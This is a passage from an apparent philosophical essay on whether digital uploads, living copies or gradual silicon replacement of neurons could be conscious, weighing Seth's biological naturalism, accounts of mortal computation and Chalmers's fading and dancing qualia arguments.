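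Seth had answered a similar objection in an earlier book by saying that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same, since the spider's body is doing well in the den. He also describes corals that release eggs and sperm into the sea in response to the same kinds of cues as their neighbours. The timing matters a great deal, but a coral never receives a signal about whether it got the timing right, so the purpose of the behaviour can't be to make later signals more predictable.

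A supporter of the principle could say that the spider's model gives mating a high probability, so staying in the den would be surprising. But if the model contains whatever natural selection favours, calling its contents predictions adds nothing to the ordinary evolutionary explanation.

Godfrey-Smith's objection weakens the connection Seth draws between his account of perception and the fact that cells rebuild themselves. Much of the account survives, and nobody denies the fact about cells. But without the connection, a computer might satisfy Seth's theory of perception, and it is unclear what cells rebuilding themselves has to do with experience.

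### Two ways to depend on a material

Seth sets out several scenarios for artificial consciousness, including one in which consciousness is a kind of computation that only certain materials can carry out. In two others, consciousness is not computation.

In his weak scenario, consciousness depends on functions that aren't computations and that only some materials can perform. They might involve electric fields, continuous change, randomness or very exact timing. As an illustration, Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on evolution in the 1990s to design circuits on reprogrammable chips. Some of the circuits relied on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on room temperature, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. A diagram of a circuit's logic would not have been enough to reproduce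 its behaviour on another chip.

If consciousness is like this, a digital upload might only approximate the functions that matter, and that approximation might not be conscious. A different kind of machine, perhaps an analogue one, might perform the functions themselves. The weak scenario counts as biological naturalism only if nothing except living material can perform them.

One worry about approximation is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until two systems that started out almost alike behave quite differently. A computer rounds its numbers, so an upload's brain activity would soon differ from what the person's would have been. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, by Ulysse Klatzmann and Adrien Doerig, compares this with the weather. Computers can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they model the climate well because chaotic systems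 keep to certain overall patterns. This suggests that an upload could keep the overall patterns of the person's brain activity even though the details would differ. Small disturbances, such as a draught from a window, also change what a person goes on to think, and we don't think they threaten the person's consciousness.

In Seth's strong scenario, consciousness depends on the living material itself, which could mean two things. The relevant functions may be defined partly by their material, as digestion is. Or consciousness may be connected directly with the intrinsic properties of living matter, rather than through functions, in the spirit of Searle. Seth leans towards the strong scenario but doesn't choose between these readings. He allows that what look like intrinsic properties may always turn out to be patterns of organisation at some finer level. If so, he says, life would still matter,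 because those patterns would be what makes something alive.

This concession means Seth need not insist on carbon, since other molecules might be organised in the same way. It gives little support to the claim that a digital upload would be conscious, because the computer would only calculate how the molecules interact, and on either reading Seth thinks consciousness requires the actual interactions.

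According to the newsletter post, Dung and the neuroscientist David Reichert object to an assumption behind both scenarios. Seth often writes as if no ordinary computer could be conscious unless computational functionalism were true. But a computer also has causal powers that don't come from its program, as Searle granted. It might be conscious because of some pattern of causes and effects that isn't a computation, or even because of what it is made of. So refuting computational functionalism wouldn't be enough to rule out conscious uploads.

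### Whether life makes the difference

To rule uploads out, Seth needs a feature that consciousness requires and that only living things can have. Many of his critics think he hasn't shown that consciousness requires any of the features he discusses. In a commentary quoted in the newsletter post, the philosopher Matthias Michel observes that sponges, bacteria and yeast may be good at minimising free energy too. People under general anaesthetic still digest, breathe and fight infections. Stephen Fleming and Nicholas Shea add that predictive processing plausibly happens throughout the brain, in which case it doesn't distinguish conscious from unconscious processing.

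Seth can reply that he never said these features were sufficient. Petrol alone doesn't make a car move, but the car still needs it. We know what petrol does, though, because we can drain the tank and see what happens. Nobody can test autopoiesis this way, because when a brain's cells stop rebuilding themselves, the brain stops working altogether. Here too, nobody can study the biology and the function separately.

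Seth remarks that every conscious system we know of is alive, and that this makes his view no more speculative than computational functionalism. Klatzmann and Doerig answer that every conscious system we know of also lives on Earth. Their reply would be decisive if Seth took his observation as proof, but he claims only that his view is no more speculative than its rival. That is harder to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether an upload would be conscious. In *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, a response to Seth's article, Reichert objects that much of the article describes how biology differs from computers, when it needs to explain why the difference should matter.

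The biochemist Nick Lane has a more specific proposal, which Seth cites as support. Metabolism maintains a voltage across the membrane of every bacterium, and Lane thinks this voltage gives the cell an overall reading of how it is doing. Animal cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria and also have strong electric fields. He suggests that these fields influence neurons, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the mitochondrial processes that generate them. This at least predicts a difference between a conscious brain and an unconscious one. But mitochondria also supply neurons with energy, so a drug that disrupts them could interfere with the brain's signalling too. Even if Lane is right that anaesthetics disrupt these processes, the loss of consciousness might be due to the change in the fields or to the change in signalling.

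Klatzmann and Doerig present a dilemma for anyone who relies on autopoiesis. If autopoiesis gives brains abilities that no machine could match, researchers can look for those abilities once Seth has said what they are and how they affect consciousness. If it gives brains no such abilities, a chip could in principle take over part of a patient's brain without changing anything she does or reports. Researchers ultimately rely on reports and behaviour to study consciousness, so no experiment could show that she had lost any experience. Klatzmann and Doerig regard a theory with this consequence as scientifically useless, though possibly true.

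They argue that the problem already arises with implants. A blind patient with electrodes surgically placed in her visual cortex reported simple visual experiences, and they say that anyone who thinks biology has a special role would have to doubt her report. Seth needn't accept this, because the electrodes stimulated living cortex. The chip is a better example, but it is a problem for both sides, because the patient's reports wouldn't be evidence that her experience *had* survived either.

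Both options raise problems for Seth. If consciousness depends on abilities that ordinary computers can't have, and frogs are conscious, then no such computer could ever do everything a frog can do. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel grants that computers can't do this yet, but thinks their progress so far suggests they might. Seth mostly separates ability from consciousness. He thinks a sufficiently accurate simulation may count as really intelligent, since intelligence is broadly about what a system does, though he suspects some biological forms of intelligence can never be simulated.

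Unlike Searle, Seth expects a machine that seems conscious to keep seeming so even to people who know how it works, just as the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The newsletter post expresses more hope that people's beliefs would change how the machine seemed to them.

### Whether only life has these features

A second group of objections concerns whether the features Seth lists are unique to living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks that most of them are, but only for now. Engineers already build AI systems based on the free energy principle, chips that change continuously over time, and robots with bodies. Self-maintenance may follow, because if it was useful to animals it could be useful to machines. A biological naturalist who picks one of these features may soon have to call some machine alive,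 and avoiding this by repeatedly switching to whatever features machines still lack would leave them without a settled theory.

To avoid this problem, Kleiner suggests defining biological naturalism without listing any features. He starts from a general form of functionalism, which says roughly that every creature able to feel pain shares a certain kind of organisation, and that some mathematical description, not necessarily a computer program, captures it. Biological naturalism is then the claim that no such description exists. On this definition, an upload can't be conscious by virtue of its organisation, because every program is a formal description. But the definition leaves out cells, metabolism and even life. Someone who believed that consciousness depended on an indescribable soul could accept it, so it no longer seems specifically biological.

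In a reply to Seth quoted in the newsletter post, Schwitzgebel contends that a robot could be autopoietic and that desktop computers arguably already are. The claim about desktops is hard to support under Seth's definition of autopoiesis, because a computer can run its own fan and repair its own files but relies on a factory for every physical part. The claim about robots is harder to dismiss, because the definition doesn't require organic parts.

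The biologist Michael Levin's laboratory made "xenobots", clusters of frog cells that organise themselves and behave in ways such cells never do in a frog. Seth thinks they show how much more living material can do than the passive stuff that computational functionalists have in mind. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on his article, draws the opposite lesson from similar discoveries, including hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and unexpected abilities in very simple systems. It argues that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious. These discoveries are limited evidence about uploads, since an unexpected ability needn't come with any experience. But they do make a sharp line between the living and the engineered look less secure, and Seth's view depends on there being at least a rough one.

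### A simulated body with something to lose

An ordinary upload has no body to look after, so engineers might try to address Seth's account by simulating the body along with the brain. The upload would get hungry and tired, and they could set the program to erase itself permanently if its simulated heart stopped.

Seth says that a virtual body in a virtual world should be good enough if computation is sufficient for consciousness. He doubts that computation is sufficient, and if it isn't, the simulated body only gives the computer more to calculate. The upload would be in real danger of deletion, but someone could remove that danger by changing a line of code, and the upload would carry on as before. Nobody can remove a cell's need to maintain itself, because a cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart.

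A robot body would come closer. Seth accepts that a robot that had to find its own electricity and avoid damage could have real, non-biological self-regulation. He denies that this would amount to autopoiesis, because the robot wouldn't produce its own parts. But if it did, and regularly rebuilt even the chips on which the upload ran, it would be hard for Seth to say that the robot isn't alive, because he is willing to consider life without carbon.

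Seth might still say that the upload wasn't conscious, because it would be a program that someone could pause, copy and move to another machine, whereas he thinks a brain has no dividing line between its processing and its living material. That answer would be consistent, but it requires the system not only to be alive but also to perceive and think through activity that is inseparable from the activity that keeps it alive. Seth doesn't say how inseparable they have to be, and a robot that rebuilds its own chips might meet a looser standard.

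### Scan, living copy and replacement

A digital upload on ordinary hardware would not be conscious if Seth's strong scenario is correct, and probably would not be if the weak one is. He writes that his case may be "wrong altogether".

The living copy would consist of cells that maintain themselves, so it would meet Seth's requirement. It would have a better claim to consciousness with a body than as a brain in a dish, because he thinks a body is very important to consciousness and perhaps necessary. He regards brain organoids, which have no body, as an interesting test. Synthetic cells should also meet his requirement as long as they are alive. Biologists have so far only modified existing cells, but he gives no reason why cells built from scratch would be worse.

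Seth expects that gradually replacing parts of a person's brain with silicon would change or remove their experience, possibly without the person noticing. His claim that only living systems are conscious doesn't clearly imply this. Suppose surgeons have replaced every neuron with silicon but left the rest of the body intact. The patient's heart beats, their wounds heal, and the silicon brain predicts and regulates a living body that will die if it does the job badly. The patient is still a living system by any ordinary standard, so Seth's claim doesn't rule out that they are conscious. The part of his argument that starts from the regulation of the body doesn't rule it out either. Only the part about neurons that keep themselves alive does, and it relies on the disputed link between metabolism and perception.

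## Functionalist views that still rule out a digital upload

In one of Seth's scenarios, consciousness is a kind of computation that only certain materials can carry out. Someone who believes this agrees with functionalists about what consciousness is but may still agree with Seth about uploads. The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of how a function can restrict materials. Something is a bicycle chain because of the job it does, but a chain made of Swiss cheese would do that job terribly. Saad's tethering views apply the same idea to consciousness and the brain. Their defenders have to say what a brain does that an accurate simulation of it doesn't.

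### Settings that fit only one device

An ordinary program is separate from the machine that runs it. If a laptop breaks, its owner can run the same program on another. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a different kind of computing, in which a device learns to use the quirks of its own components. Its settings are useless on any other device, so what it has learned "dies with the hardware", a phrase quoted in Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024). Hinton called this *mortal computation*, and ordinary computation *immortal*.

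Imagine a small analogue chip with two light sensors, which has to report which side is brighter. It multiplies each sensor's reading by an adjustable setting and adds the results. A positive total means left and a negative one means right. With perfect components, settings of 1 and −1 would work, but this chip's left-hand component passes on only 80% of its signal. Nobody measures the fault. Training simply adjusts the settings until the answers come out right, and they end up at 1.25 and −1. If the left sensor reads 8 and the right one reads 10, the total is

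(0.8 × 1.25 × 8) − (1 × 1 × 10) = −2

and the chip correctly reports that the right side is brighter. An engineer then copies the settings to a second chip, on which the left-hand component is perfect and the right-hand one passes on 80%. With the same light, the total is

(1 × 1.25 × 8) − (0.8 × 1 × 10) = +2

and the second chip gets the answer wrong. The engineer could easily correct for one faulty component. If there were billions, each distorting its signal in its own way, it might be simpler to train the second chip from scratch.

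Such devices are attractive because they save energy. Ororbia and Friston (2023) report in *Mortal Computation* that a conventional computer uses nearly 100 times as much power to move data between its memory and its processor as to do arithmetic on the data. A chip that computes inside its memory saves most of the power used to move data.

Their definition of a mortal computer is stricter than Hinton's. The computer must also have a boundary and act to keep itself in working order, so the two-sensor chip wouldn't qualify. But it needn't be alive. The existing examples they list include organoids, fungi and the homeostat, an electrical device from the 1940s that adjusted its own connections until it was stable. Hardly anyone thinks the homeostat felt anything, so being a mortal computer is presumably not enough for consciousness. It could still be necessary, in which case an upload on an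 ordinary computer probably wouldn't be conscious.

### Kleiner's argument that consciousness can't be a program

Kleiner argues that computational functionalists are committed to this. With a frog as the example, his argument goes as follows.

1. If computational functionalism is true, there is some computation that every creature capable of pain can perform.
2. A program is a combination of basic operations from a fixed list, such as adding two numbers or moving a number to another place in memory. Anything that can run the program can therefore perform the operations on the list.
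3. A frog can feel pain, but it can't perform such a list of operations. Nobody can program a frog.
4. So the computation in step 1 isn't a program.
5. Programmers can write a program for any computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out. So the computation in step 1 isn't one of those either, and must be mortal.

Step 2 is doubtful. The turnstile in Chalmers's account of computation follows a few rules that a programmer could write down, yet it can't add numbers or move them around. Kleiner's reasoning implies that what the turnstile does isn't a program and so must be a mortal computation. That seems wrong, because the same rules work in any other turnstile.

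Kleiner could reply that a laptop following the turnstile's rules performs a different computation, since it carries out many operations that the turnstile doesn't. This is a consistent way to count computations, but functionalists needn't use it. They think a brain and its upload share a pattern of steps at some higher level, as the laptop and the turnstile do.

Kleiner does not rule out conscious software. He allows that immortal computations might be able to realise consciousness even if consciousness is a mortal computation, and he notes that mortal computation has so far been defined only negatively. He also distinguishes two readings of Hinton. On the weaker reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details the programmer doesn't fully know. The two-sensor chip is mortal in this sense, and if brains are too, a good enough scan would supply the missing details. On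 the stronger reading, the hardware does something that no Turing machine does. Kleiner's conclusion depends on the stronger reading, as does any argument that mortal computation rules out uploads in principle.

### Computation without layers

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru try to identify what the brain does differently. Milinkovic (2026) gives biological computation three defining properties in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*.

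The brain's computation is *hybrid* because it combines separate events, such as the firing of a neuron, with voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly. Some neurons never fire and instead signal by raising and lowering their voltage. In Milinkovic and Aru's talk, *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic cites 1990s work suggesting that these smooth signals can carry more information per second than firing.

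Like Seth, Milinkovic sees no clear line between software and hardware in the brain. On this view, the brain's computation is *inseparable across scales*, so a change to the channels in a cell's membrane may change what the whole network computes.

Computation in the brain is also *energetically grounded*, meaning that the brain's limited energy supply shapes what it computes as well as how fast. Some neurons that don't need to fire fast adjust their potassium channels instead of adding more sodium channels, so each firing uses less energy. Milinkovic suggests that the brain uses the same processes at several scales because separate layers like a computer's would take too much energy.

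He concludes that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate". He doesn't claim to know that consciousness depends on this kind of computation, but says that if it does, engineers may need new kinds of machine and not just better programs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that he and Aru haven't shown why these three properties should be part of what consciousness is, rather than features of how biology happens to produce it. He and Aru point to a similarity between the properties and experience, which is unified and coherent over time. But their point about energy seems to strengthen the objection, because if brains lack clean layers since layers use a lot of energy, the lack may be only a way of saving energy.

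The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini also thinks brains compute in their own way. On his account, a device computes if its function is to process inputs by a rule that depends on certain differences among them and not on what they are made of. Digital computers do this with strings of separate symbols and analogue computers with continuous quantities. Piccinini thinks neurons do neither, because spikes are all-or-nothing, like symbols, but matter mostly for their rate and timing, which vary continuously.

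Piccinini treats thinking as computation of this third kind, but he takes seriously the idea that consciousness depends partly on functions that aren't computations. A functionalist who holds this view can deny that any program is enough for experience. Piccinini doubts that anyone could build a realistic simulation of a human brain, and he doubts that such a simulation would be conscious. According to *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (Wang, 2026), he is pessimistic about the technology because the brain's causes and effects span too many levels to reproduce. By Piccinini's own definition, though, no computation is tied to one material, so even the brain's special kind could in principle occur in something other than neurons.

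### Simulating the chip on a laptop

The engineer who failed to copy the settings to a second chip could instead measure the first chip's components, enter both the 0.8 and the 1.25 into a laptop, and have the laptop do the sum. The result will match the first chip's for every pair of readings. Her earlier attempt failed because she copied the settings without the quirks they had adapted to, but a digital upload is supposed to copy both. So if performing a certain computation makes a brain conscious, an accurate simulation ought to be conscious too, even if the original was mortal. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly argues that a simulated bodily process may perform a similar function to the biological one despite differing physically, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that consciousness needs biology.

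One reply, from Milinkovic, is that digital machines only approximate continuous change and physical time. If approximation were the only problem, better computers would solve it. A laptop typically rounds numbers at about the sixteenth digit, and heat makes the voltages in a real chip jitter by far more than that. Neurons are noisy too, because their channels open and close partly at random, so a brain already tolerates much larger differences from one moment to the next than careful rounding would introduce. A slow simulation might need an hour to compute one second of brain activity, but a faster one could keep pace with the brain.

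A more promising reply is that the simulation performs a different computation. In the chip, two currents meet in a wire and add up, whereas the laptop's processor fetches a number, multiplies it, stores the result and fetches the next. Milinkovic says that a step-by-step machine can encode many things happening at once, but that encoding them isn't the same as their happening. If consciousness depends on how a system gets from one state to the next, an upload might go through all the right states and still not be conscious. This position is consistent, but functionalists need a reason to care about such details other than wanting to exclude computers.

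In *Functionalism, Integrity, and Digital Consciousness* (2024), the philosopher Derek Shiller accepts that consciousness may depend on how a system is organised, but he thinks a system can fit a description of that organisation without really having it. He proposes that the system's parts must correspond in a straightforward way to physical things, last over time, and play their roles through their own internal causal powers. In a puppet show, the wolf puppet chases the pig puppet only because somebody moves them both. Shiller had current neural networks in mind, but an upload on an ordinary computer seems to have the same problem. A real neuron fires because of what its own membrane does, whereas a simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory. The processor reads those numbers, calculates what the neuron would do, and writes in new ones.

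Shiller's requirement helps to explain why a man with a rule book isn't a good substitute for a brain. But the numbers in a computer's memory are physical charges that affect what the processor does next, so they aren't quite as passive as puppets. The requirement also seems to imply that Haugeland's Chinese speaker isn't conscious, or at least might not be, because her neurons fire only when a demon sets them off. Some people will find this as hard to believe as any claim made by defenders of uploading.

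Integrated information theory makes the same sort of distinction mathematically. It measures how much the parts of a physical system influence one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. *From cacophony to hierarchy* counts it as functionalist in a broad sense, because anything with the same physical pattern of influence would have the same experience, whatever it was made of. In one of its examples, a network of four simple on-off units scores about 391, while a computer made of 117 units gives exactly the same outputs but scores less than 6. By this measure, a brain simulation on an ordinary computer would probably have very little consciousness. Oddly, the theory also implies that another network, which has only six units but scores over 11,000, has some kind of experience.

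Shiller's requirement and integrated information theory both give functionalists a principled reason to exclude ordinary computers, but neither requires computation to be mortal. Engineers could design a chip with a separate circuit for each simulated neuron and settings that could be copied to another chip of the same kind. An upload on that chip would be immortal, and it might meet both standards. The accounts of mortal computation explain why brains are hard to copy. Showing that a successful copy would feel nothing requires the further claim that the physical way a system computes matters to experience, which comes close to Block's view that the mechanism matters.

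### Wang's dilemma

The philosopher Wang Huaping argues that uploading is a bad choice even if an upload could be conscious, because the consciousness would belong to the upload and not to you. If the upload isn't conscious, he sees no point in continuing as one.

Wang relies on three features of mortal computation that he also finds in consciousness. First, mortal computation uses energy continuously, and the brain uses markedly less energy in deep anaesthesia or coma. Second, the computation is specific to one device, much as an experience always belongs to a particular subject. Third, it degrades irreversibly, as consciousness fades in degenerative disease and death.

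Two of these marks do little to exclude uploads, because a data centre also needs constant power and eventually wears out. Wang's dilemma depends mainly on the other one, that the computation is peculiar to one device. But a mental state can belong to one subject without the settings behind it being impossible to copy, just as two people can have toothaches that feel exactly alike. Wang's claim that a conscious upload wouldn't be you may still be true, but it is a claim about personal identity, and people who think survival consists in keeping one's memories and character will reject it. For them, mortal computation counts against uploading only if it shows that the upload would feel nothing.

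### How much detail a copy needs

A functionalist can also deny that an upload would be conscious if the copy leaves out part of the relevant function. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap ranks possible levels of detail for an emulation, from rough models of whole brain regions down to the quantum behaviour of molecules. Most experts at their workshop expected an emulation to need a level of detail between a network of firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemicals of metabolism.

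In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that we have good reason to doubt that a wiring diagram alone would be enough, though he doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against emulation. The diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other substances that alter how neurons respond. In the worm *C. elegans*, such substances act on every neuron and synapse. They can switch a cell from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. The diagram also omits hormones such as testosterone and cortisol. Drugs can make a person sleepy, excited or calm within minutes, probably without changing the wiring.

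Mandelbaum thinks this evidence leaves either a biological theory of consciousness or what he calls subneural functionalism, on which the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. Subneural functionalists can still believe in conscious uploads, but they lose the main practical attraction of emulation, that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it in detail. Sandberg once estimated a 50% chance that emulation would succeed by 2064. If a copy has to include every molecule, Mandelbaum thinks the project is hopeless for the foreseeable future and may be too much for any computer.

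The effects of mood-altering drugs are strong evidence against the idea that a person could be reconstructed from a wiring diagram alone, but they don't show that a copy needs every molecule. A drug that changes someone's mood also changes which of their neurons fire and when, so a model that included those effects might preserve the mood without tracking each molecule of serotonin.

Mandelbaum adds that a copy without feelings might not behave like the original, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way about it. An upload with no wants would have no reason to do anything, so people might notice that the upload had failed. But a program that reproduced the effects of wanting would presumably act the same way whether or not it felt anything.

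### The three procedures

If the brain's computation is mortal only because nobody knows all its details, a digital upload from a complete enough scan could be conscious. If Milinkovic and Aru are right about the brain, and consciousness depends on the properties they describe, an upload on an ordinary computer would not be conscious, though one on some new kind of machine might be. Shiller's requirement and integrated information theory also count against consciousness on an ordinary computer, but they leave open whether the same upload could be conscious on a chip whose physical parts correspond to the neurons.

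A living copy would compute in the biological way, so on these views it has a good chance of being conscious. But if its cells differ slightly from the originals, connections copied exactly from the person's brain may not suit them, just as the first chip's settings didn't suit the second. The copy might wake up conscious but confused, and have to relearn much of what the person knew. Living cells alone may not be enough. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws on Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop's argument that neurons wired into a machine as mere components don't bring meaning with them unless they keep the self-maintaining activity they had in an organism.

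Wang thinks gradual replacement would fail, even though it lets the rest of the brain adjust to each new part. He accepts that a silicon part equivalent to a neuron is conceivable, but he doubts that the laws of nature allow one, because a neuron does its job with the help of nearby blood vessels and supporting cells. He doesn't think the brain's ordinary turnover of material poses the same threat, because the brain maintains itself during that turnover, whereas in gradual replacement engineers take over that work from outside. According to the forum post on computational functionalism, a faithful replacement chip would have to detect each neurotransmitter at every point on its surface, release new ones, and recycle the ingredients to avoid running out. Its designers might find that the only way to make such a chip was to make a neuron, in which case the patient would end up with a living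 copy of their brain rather than a digital one.

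## The argument from replacing neurons one by one

The main argument that an upload would be conscious is based on a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a patient's neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that the patient would stop feeling anything during this process.

The argument began as a reply to Searle. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of a person's brain cells with chips, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He wrote that you would probably "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now", but that on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Haugeland's demon, which sets off a Chinese speaker's neurons by hand, comes from the same set of replies. In Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981),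 scientists keep a man's neurons but disconnect them, putting them in separate baths and making each one fire exactly when it would have fired in his head. It is hard to say when, if ever, his experience ends. Tom Cuda used gradual replacement in 1985 to argue against "neural chauvinism", the idea that only neurons can support a mind.

### Fading qualia

The standard version is in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. Chalmers defends the principle that two systems with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, have exactly the same kinds of experience. The level is fine enough if a description of the organisation at that level determines everything the system is disposed to do. Zuboff's scattered neurons don't share the man's original organisation,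 because they fire on cue and no longer affect one another.

In this thought experiment, a patient called Ruth is watching a basketball game with a throbbing headache. The players wear bright red and yellow, and the crowd is loud. A surgeon replaces one of her neurons with a chip. Devices on the chip convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other devices convert the result back into electrical and chemical signals. When the surgeon replaces the neuron next to it, the two chips can communicate digitally, so the chemistry between them is no longer necessary. Once every neuron has been replaced, no neural chemistry is left, but the silicon brain still receives signals from Ruth's eyes and moves her mouth.

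The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that the finished silicon brain feels nothing.
2. Ruth had vivid experiences at the start, so they must disappear somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
3. They don't disappear suddenly, because the loss of one neuron can't remove a whole scene's worth of vivid experience.
4. They don't disappear gradually, because Ruth would then go through a stage at which she was conscious, rational and attentive, and wrong about almost everything she was experiencing.
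5. So the supposition in step 1 is false, and the silicon brain is conscious.

Chalmers offers the neuron-replacement argument as a reason to find one view more plausible than another, not as a proof. The argument concerns only what the laws of our world allow, and he accepts that a silicon brain without experience is conceivable.

In support of step 3, he points out that if replacing one neuron ended Ruth's experience, the surgeon could turn her experience on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. The surgeon could also replace the neuron a few molecules at a time, in which case replacing just a few molecules would end her experience, and no known fundamental law contains a jump like that.

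Some things collapse abruptly when a cause changes slightly, and the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez suggested in 2024 that experience might be one of them. Mogensen (2025) describes their model in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. The vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L depends on the number of active neurons. Vividness holds steady when this rate is zero. If L is 0, there is a stable vivid state at H = 1. As L falls to −0.25, the stable value drops only to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the only steady value is 0, so losing one more neuron would make experience collapse. Even then, H would pass through every value between 0.71 and 0, so Ruth would still go through a faded stage, however short. Mogensen adds that nobody has given a reason to think that vividness follows an equation like this.

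Step 4 is the more interesting one. Halfway through, Ruth might see pale pink where she used to see bright red, hear the crowd as a distant rumble, and feel only a twinge in her head. But she would still exclaim at the bright uniforms and complain about her headache. Chalmers thinks she would sincerely judge that her head was throbbing, since every process involved in judging works as before. He acknowledges that experience also fades in ordinary life, such as when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade with it. People with Anton syndrome are blind because of brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers says their reasoning is impaired, whereas Ruth's works as well as before.

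In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagines a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with chips. She realises that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly say "I see a red object in front of me". She is right about her experience but has lost control of her behaviour. Chalmers answers that nothing in her brain could be her horror. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if she were seeing normally and felt no horror, and Searle is unlikely to attribute the horror to the chips. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks, as most physicalists do, that a new belief requires a change in how the brain is working.

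### Dancing qualia

Even if the silicon brain is conscious, it might see blue where Ruth saw red. Her experience could shift slowly through purple as the surgeon worked, and at every stage she would still see as many distinct colours as she said she did. The fading argument doesn't rule this out, so Chalmers adds a second argument.

The surgery can be divided into ten stages, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change Ruth's experience enough for a person to notice. For that stage, the surgeon leaves Ruth's tissue in place, installs the equivalent silicon circuit as a backup, and adds a switch to put either one in control. When the surgeon flips the switch back and forth, the colour Ruth sees in the uniforms changes. But her organisation is the same in both positions, so she goes on watching the game and never remarks on the change.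 Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could miss such a change while looking straight at it. The same set-up could make a headache come and go, so it also counts against the idea that silicon feels nothing.

He admits that the argument doesn't exclude changes too small to notice, or changes at the edge of vision when Ruth is attending to something else. In the 1990s he thought it was more powerful than the fading argument, but according to Mogensen he now thinks the fading argument is the stronger one.

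Chalmers also warns that the molecules in a healthy brain change all the time while its organisation stays the same, so if experience depended on molecular details, our experiences of colour might be switching back and forth now without our noticing. He thinks the only principled place to draw a line is at the level of organisation. That seems too strong, because Block, for instance, can say that experience depends on the conversion between electrical and chemical signals, which continues as a cell's molecules are replaced but stops when chips take over.

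### Ruth at 0, 50 and 100 per cent

Before the surgery, Ruth says that the uniforms are bright and that her head hurts badly, and everyone agrees that she is right. She says the same after the surgeon has replaced half of her neurons, chosen at random, and again after the surgeon has replaced the rest. The theories differ only over what she feels when she says it.

| View | Half replaced | Fully replaced |
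|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | A throbbing headache and bright colours | The same |
| Strict identity theory | Only those experiences whose brain states can still occur | None of the experiences she had before |
| Searle | As before if the chips share the relevant causal powers of neurons, and otherwise less | As before, or nothing |
| Block | Perhaps as before, perhaps something different that she can't detect | At best an even chance of feeling anything |
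| Godfrey-Smith | Something a little different, with small differences in behaviour too | Something very different, or nothing |
| Seth | Probably something altered or reduced, possibly without her noticing | Probably nothing, though her body is still alive |

Chalmers remarks that performing the experiment would be pointless, because we already know that the patient would report no change. In his later essay on uploading, he predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly silicon brains, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right about what people would believe, but the patients' reports wouldn't settle whether they are conscious, because both sides expect the patients to report no change.

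### Whether Ruth could be so wrong

Block thinks this begs the question, as he said in a reply to the philosopher Michael Tye, who had endorsed a version of the argument. As Godfrey-Smith explains the point, new hardware might change what the person feels even if it made no difference to behaviour, and whether it would is the point in dispute.

The charge is easiest to see in the case of the switch, because a change in experience is different from noticing that change. To notice that the uniforms have turned from red to blue, Ruth has to remember how they looked a moment ago, compare that with how they look now, and register a difference. The surgeon has designed the circuits so that the switch disturbs none of this processing, so we know in advance that she won't register a change, whether or not her experience changes.

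Chalmers can answer that he isn't assuming his conclusion, because he relies on the general fact that alert, rational people can tell roughly what they are experiencing. According to Mogensen, Block replies in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that half-replaced Ruth does have a pathology, in a natural sense of the word, since the processes she uses to examine her experience give her badly wrong answers. If Chalmers insists that she is healthy because her organisation is normal, he assumes that being in touch with one's experience depends only on organisation.

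The evidence for the general fact also comes entirely from people with living neurons, so it can't show whether the accuracy of their reports depends on their organisation or their biology.

Some theories imply that even healthy people may have experiences they can't report. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that loops of activity in small areas at the back of the brain are enough for visual experience, and this activity need not be available to the parts of the brain that produce reports. If he is right, step 4 relies on a rule that already has exceptions in healthy brains.

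But those exceptions are much milder than Ruth's case. Missing details in a crowded scene is much easier to accept than the idea that someone attending to her pain could complain of a throbbing headache and reach for an aspirin when all she has is a twinge. An identity theorist can explain how such a mistake would arise, although the explanation doesn't make it likely. On this view, the complaint used to come from a neural state that was the pain, and now it comes mostly from the activity of chips, much as a fire alarm makes the same noise in a fire and in a test.

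Block's charge therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks the argument refutes the biological view. It is less damaging when the argument is addressed to someone who hasn't chosen a theory, because that person may reasonably find it more likely that people can recognise their own headaches than that headaches require neurons.

### Whether a chip can do a neuron's job

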